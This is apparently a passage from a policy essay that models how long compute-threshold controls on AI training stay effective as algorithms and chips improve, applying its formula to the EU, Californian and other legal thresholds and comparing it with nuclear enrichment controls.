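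Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models like these, so its tests need checking against others. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 13 realistic attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leading models. GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with Mythos Preview at writing one kind of exploit but not at running a whole attack.

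In the spring, Uren predicted that the head start would be more or less over by June. That was too early, since the best open model that month was still well behind. The guess of a year or two in Hyperdimensional's spring essay looks too long for exploit writing but could still be right for complete attacks. The American order that shut off Mythos 5 in June had little effect on the outcome, because officials lifted it at the end of the month and it never applied to the Chinese companies that were catching up.

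Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead might have been enough for some defenders, because the owners of important software could repair it themselves with a private copy of the model. They expect biology to be much harder, because developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment take far longer. If a biological capability spread as quickly as Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, defenders would have four or five months. That might be enough time to start screening more DNA orders, but hardly enough to build factories for protective equipment.

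## How long a computing chokepoint lasts

A control on training compute can delay only people who have to train a model themselves, since anyone who can download a model with the same capability does not need to. The delay depends on how much compute the capability first required, the smallest training run the control can catch, and how fast the required compute falls. On current estimates, the delay is usually a few years.

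### The formula

Let *C* be the number of operations in the first training run that produced the capability, and let *T* be the control threshold, also in operations. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is *C* ÷ *r*^*t*. The control stops working when this equals *T*:

*C* ÷ *r*^*t* = *T*

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *T*) ÷ ln *r*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

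A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations is 50 times the 10^25 mark that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, and 500 times an illustrative threshold of 10^24, which is also the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. If the computation needed to match that run's result falls to a third each year, it will be about 2 × 10^24 operations after five years and 7 × 10^23 after six, dropping below the threshold after 5.7 years.

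The same run would take 50,000 H100s a little under four months at the speed MIRI assumes for the chip, and a run of 10^24 would take 100 of them the same time. A rule that applied only to groups of more than 100 chips would therefore start with the same ratio of 500. But chip performance also improves, by about 1.8-fold a year if measured by the 200-fold difference between the two Nvidia chips that Epoch AI compares, which were released about nine years apart. The number of chips needed therefore falls by 3 × 1.8, or about 5.4-fold a year, and the control lasts only 3.7 years.

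At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $420 million and the threshold would be about $830,000. Since a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing each year, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year and the control lasts 4.2 years. A control based on the number of chips would not last as long, because each new chip costs more than the one it replaces.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Years with a threshold in operations | Years with a threshold in chips | Years with a threshold in dollars |
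|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The threefold rate is the older standard estimate, tenfold is Epoch AI's best guess, and sixtyfold is the highest well-known estimate. The choice of unit matters most when algorithms improve slowly; at sixtyfold a year, better chips shorten the total by only about two months.

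Prices collected by Pilz and colleagues provide a rough check on whether the two kinds of progress multiply. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the operations needed every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Multiplied together, these rates imply that costs fall about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. The cost of training a model to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. That fall of at least 200-fold is a decent match, although no government would have tried to control a model that cost $1,000. For language models, the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

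Lawmakers can avoid some of the loss from better chips by defining a cluster by its total speed instead of the number of chips in it. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did this. It defined a computing cluster as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. (AGORA is an online collection of AI laws and policies.)

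But a limit on a cluster's speed doesn't limit how long it can run. A cluster just below that line, working at half its theoretical maximum, could do the run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about four months, so for this capability the definition would have missed such a cluster from the first day. Under a count of chips, a developer who can take a year instead of four months needs less than a third as many, which shortens the 3.7 years by about eight months.

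### What moves the answer

Halving the threshold adds only ln 2 ÷ ln *r* years, or about seven and a half months if progress is threefold a year, under four months if it is tenfold, and two months if it is sixtyfold. The gain is the same whether the threshold drops from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 or from 10^22 to 5 × 10^21. Slower progress lengthens the whole period, because the period's length is inversely proportional to ln *r*.

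| Change | Years at 3-fold | Years at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Halve the threshold | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Lower the threshold tenfold | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| Make each gain in efficiency take twice as long | 11.3 | 5.4 |

To get from 5.7 to 11.3 years by changing only the threshold, a government would have to lower it 500-fold, to 2 × 10^21 operations, which one H100 could perform in about three weeks. MIRI's proposal to restrict research as well as computing rests on this arithmetic. But although a government can lower a threshold by changing a number, nobody has shown that a government can halve the speed of algorithmic progress.

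Errors in *C* have a fairly small effect on the formula's result. Suppose the first developer was wasteful, and a competent follower could have used half the computing from the start. At threefold a year, the control then expires seven and a half months early. Halving the threshold would have added the same amount of time.

Errors in *r* matter more, but less than the wide spread of estimates suggests. Epoch AI's 80 percent range for the yearly fall runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, which gives periods of 9.0 years down to 1.6. A 25-fold range in the rate therefore produces less than a sixfold range in time. The duration is most sensitive to *r* when the fall is slow. At the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, the control would last almost 14 years, and if the requirement stopped falling, it would never expire.

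Unlike a reporting threshold, a limit on the chips a group can get stops hardware progress from helping it. If the group has a fixed number of H100s and can't buy better ones, only better algorithms and data can bring the capability within reach. The table shows how long such a group would wait before it could do the run in one year of computing.

| H100s the group holds | Wait at 3-fold | Wait at 10-fold |
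|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 months | 2 months |
| 1,000 | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

Limiting a group to a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have delays it by about two years if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and by about one year if it falls tenfold. Export controls and action against smuggling are therefore useful even if some chips get through. These delays assume that the group's stock of chips stays fixed, which is hard to ensure because every shipment of newer chips adds gains from better hardware. If developers can pool hardware from many places, controls applied to each place separately may fail earlier than these figures suggest.

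### The thresholds in law

Most legal thresholds are well above 10^24. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the model then counts as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A threshold of 10^23 helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but models below it may still qualify and some above it may not, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

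California's Senate Bill 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). South Korea followed on January 22 with a law that the International Trade Administration summarises in *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law in July. Illinois, California and New York all chose the same number, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's required audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

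| Law | Threshold in operations | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (a guide, not a strict test) | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | In force |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | More than 10^26 | In force |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | More than 10^26, with other conditions | In force, but with most fines deferred for at least a year |
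| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | More than 10^26 | Signed in July 2026 |

For California's law, the example run is only five times the threshold, so at threefold a year

*t* = ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years

California's threshold would cover the same capability for about eight months if the compute needed to reach it falls tenfold a year, and for less than five months if it falls sixtyfold. After that, a developer could train an equally capable model and have no obligations under California's law. The EU's lower threshold would last about three and a half years if the compute needed falls threefold a year.

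The protection that expires here is oversight, since the California law doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Developers above the computing threshold must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law counts the operations in the original training run together with those in any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't get under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

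Extra conditions can make a rule stop applying sooner. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in computing. The example run would have met both conditions at first. With its price falling threefold a year, it would have cost less than $100 million after about eleven months, well before it took fewer than 10^26 operations. South Korea's conditions include the use of state-of-the-art technology, so a later copy of an old capability may not be covered, whatever its size.

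California's legislators knowingly wrote their law for what Toner would call a frontier target. In its opening findings, they wrote that the state should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that those companies' models may in future pose catastrophic risks and require another law. It is somewhat unfair to judge the law by how long it covers a fixed capability, but people who worry about misuse need to know that it covers one only briefly.

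The 10^26-operation threshold will cover more new models over time, but more models that reproduce older capabilities will fall below it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models above the threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher, because leading developers have become reluctant to disclose how much computing they use. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

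This makes it hard to decide which way to move a threshold. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. As frontier training runs grow, that goal favors raising the threshold. If it rose to 10^27, the run in the example would immediately fall outside the law. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would instead have to fall threefold every year, reaching about 4 × 10^24 after three years. By then it would cover many companies that are far from the frontier.

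Even a modest cut to the compute threshold meets resistance. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. A Trump administration order set up a voluntary federal scheme without a numerical threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency is to decide which models the scheme covers.

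The European Commission can amend the EU's compute thresholds to take account of better algorithms and hardware. It can also designate a particular model as a systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities, however little computing it took, and that power still applies as training gets cheaper. But officials have to know that a model exists before they can designate it, and a compute threshold is useful partly because it helps them decide where to look. Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill out of a concern similar to the one behind the EU's designation power, that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

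### The same formula for enrichment

After inflation, the price of enrichment fell by about 1.4 percent a year between 1971 and 2025, so *r* was about 1.014. If a control on fissile material depended on a price 500 times higher than some threshold, it would last

ln 500 ÷ ln 1.014 ≈ 450 years

If we start from the higher price that private companies expected to charge in 1975, the price fell about 3.4 percent a year and the answer is about 180 years. Either way, the result is far longer than 5.7 or 1.5 years. This contrast is the strongest numerical form of the claim that AI controls expire while nuclear ones last.

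It is also misleading because the cost of an independent supply of fissile material fell mainly in one step, from roughly $8 billion in 2025 dollars for a diffusion plant to perhaps $300 million for a small centrifuge programme. At 1.4 percent a year, a fall of that size would take more than 200 years. If Kemp is right that a small team could build a centrifuge plant by the 1960s, the fall took about 20 years. Anyone who had used the formula with a slow, steady rate in 1945 would have been badly wrong about when poorer countries could afford enrichment.

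The calculation also assumes that price protects fissile material, although suppliers' refusals and inspections matter too. Inspectors look for missing kilograms whatever their price, so the closest nuclear equivalent of a threshold in operations is a threshold in kilograms. The amount a simple weapon needs hasn't been falling several-fold a year. If it stays the same, *r* is 1, ln *r* is zero, and the formula gives no expiry date.

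### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation assumes a steady rate for simplicity, but AI progress has also come in jumps. A new method that cuts the computing needed by a factor of *J* shortens the remaining time by ln *J* ÷ ln *r* years, where *r* is the factor by which the computing needed normally falls each year. MIRI's draft attributes a sevenfold saving to the transformer. If the computing needed normally falls threefold a year, a jump of that size would shorten the remaining time by about 1.8 years, from 5.7 years to 3.9.

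Progress may also be speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. This finding concerns one company's overall progress and is little direct evidence of how cheaply an outsider can repeat old results. But if efficiency gains did double in speed every year, a threefold fall in the first year would be followed by a ninefold fall in the second and an 81-fold fall in the third. The control would then last about 2.7 years instead of 5.7.

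Outsiders may not get all of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had redacted METR's account of what was driving the speedup, partly because publishing it might show others how to go faster. If such secrecy works, *r* is lower for a small developer than inside a leading company. A small developer may also lack the data or the engineers to use its computing well, which would make the period longer than the formula gives.

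A small run may also be unable to produce the capability at all. Josephson estimates that inventions that need large scale account for perhaps 99 percent of past gains in algorithmic efficiency. If such inventions stop helping below a certain size, the computing requirement may fall quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, suppose it falls tenfold a year until it reaches 10^25 operations and only 1.57-fold a year after that. It then takes 1.7 years to reach 10^25 and another 5.1 to reach 10^24, so the control lasts 6.8 years instead of 2.7. If the requirement never drops below 10^25, a threshold of 10^24 works indefinitely.

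Nobody knows where such a floor would be for a dangerous capability, and counting on one would be unwise. Josephson himself warns that significant gains might occur below whatever threshold a government chooses. Reasoning models add to the difficulty, since a threshold on training doesn't cover the computing they use for each answer.

Everything so far also assumes that nobody leaks, steals or publishes the weights. A leak to the people the control was meant to stop ends the period at once, whatever *C*, *T* and *r* are. Suppose the chance of such a leak is 20 percent a year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that a control lasts its full 5.7 years is then about 28 percent. Slowing progress enough to double the period to 11.3 years would reduce that chance to about 8 percent, so without better security, much of the extra time would add little protection.

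Open releases can end a computing chokepoint just as abruptly. The best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months, which is shorter than any period in the first table. A company may train such a model with computing power well above every legal threshold, comply with all the requirements that apply, and then publish the weights. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2, for example, can run it on about ten H100s, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep without inspection.
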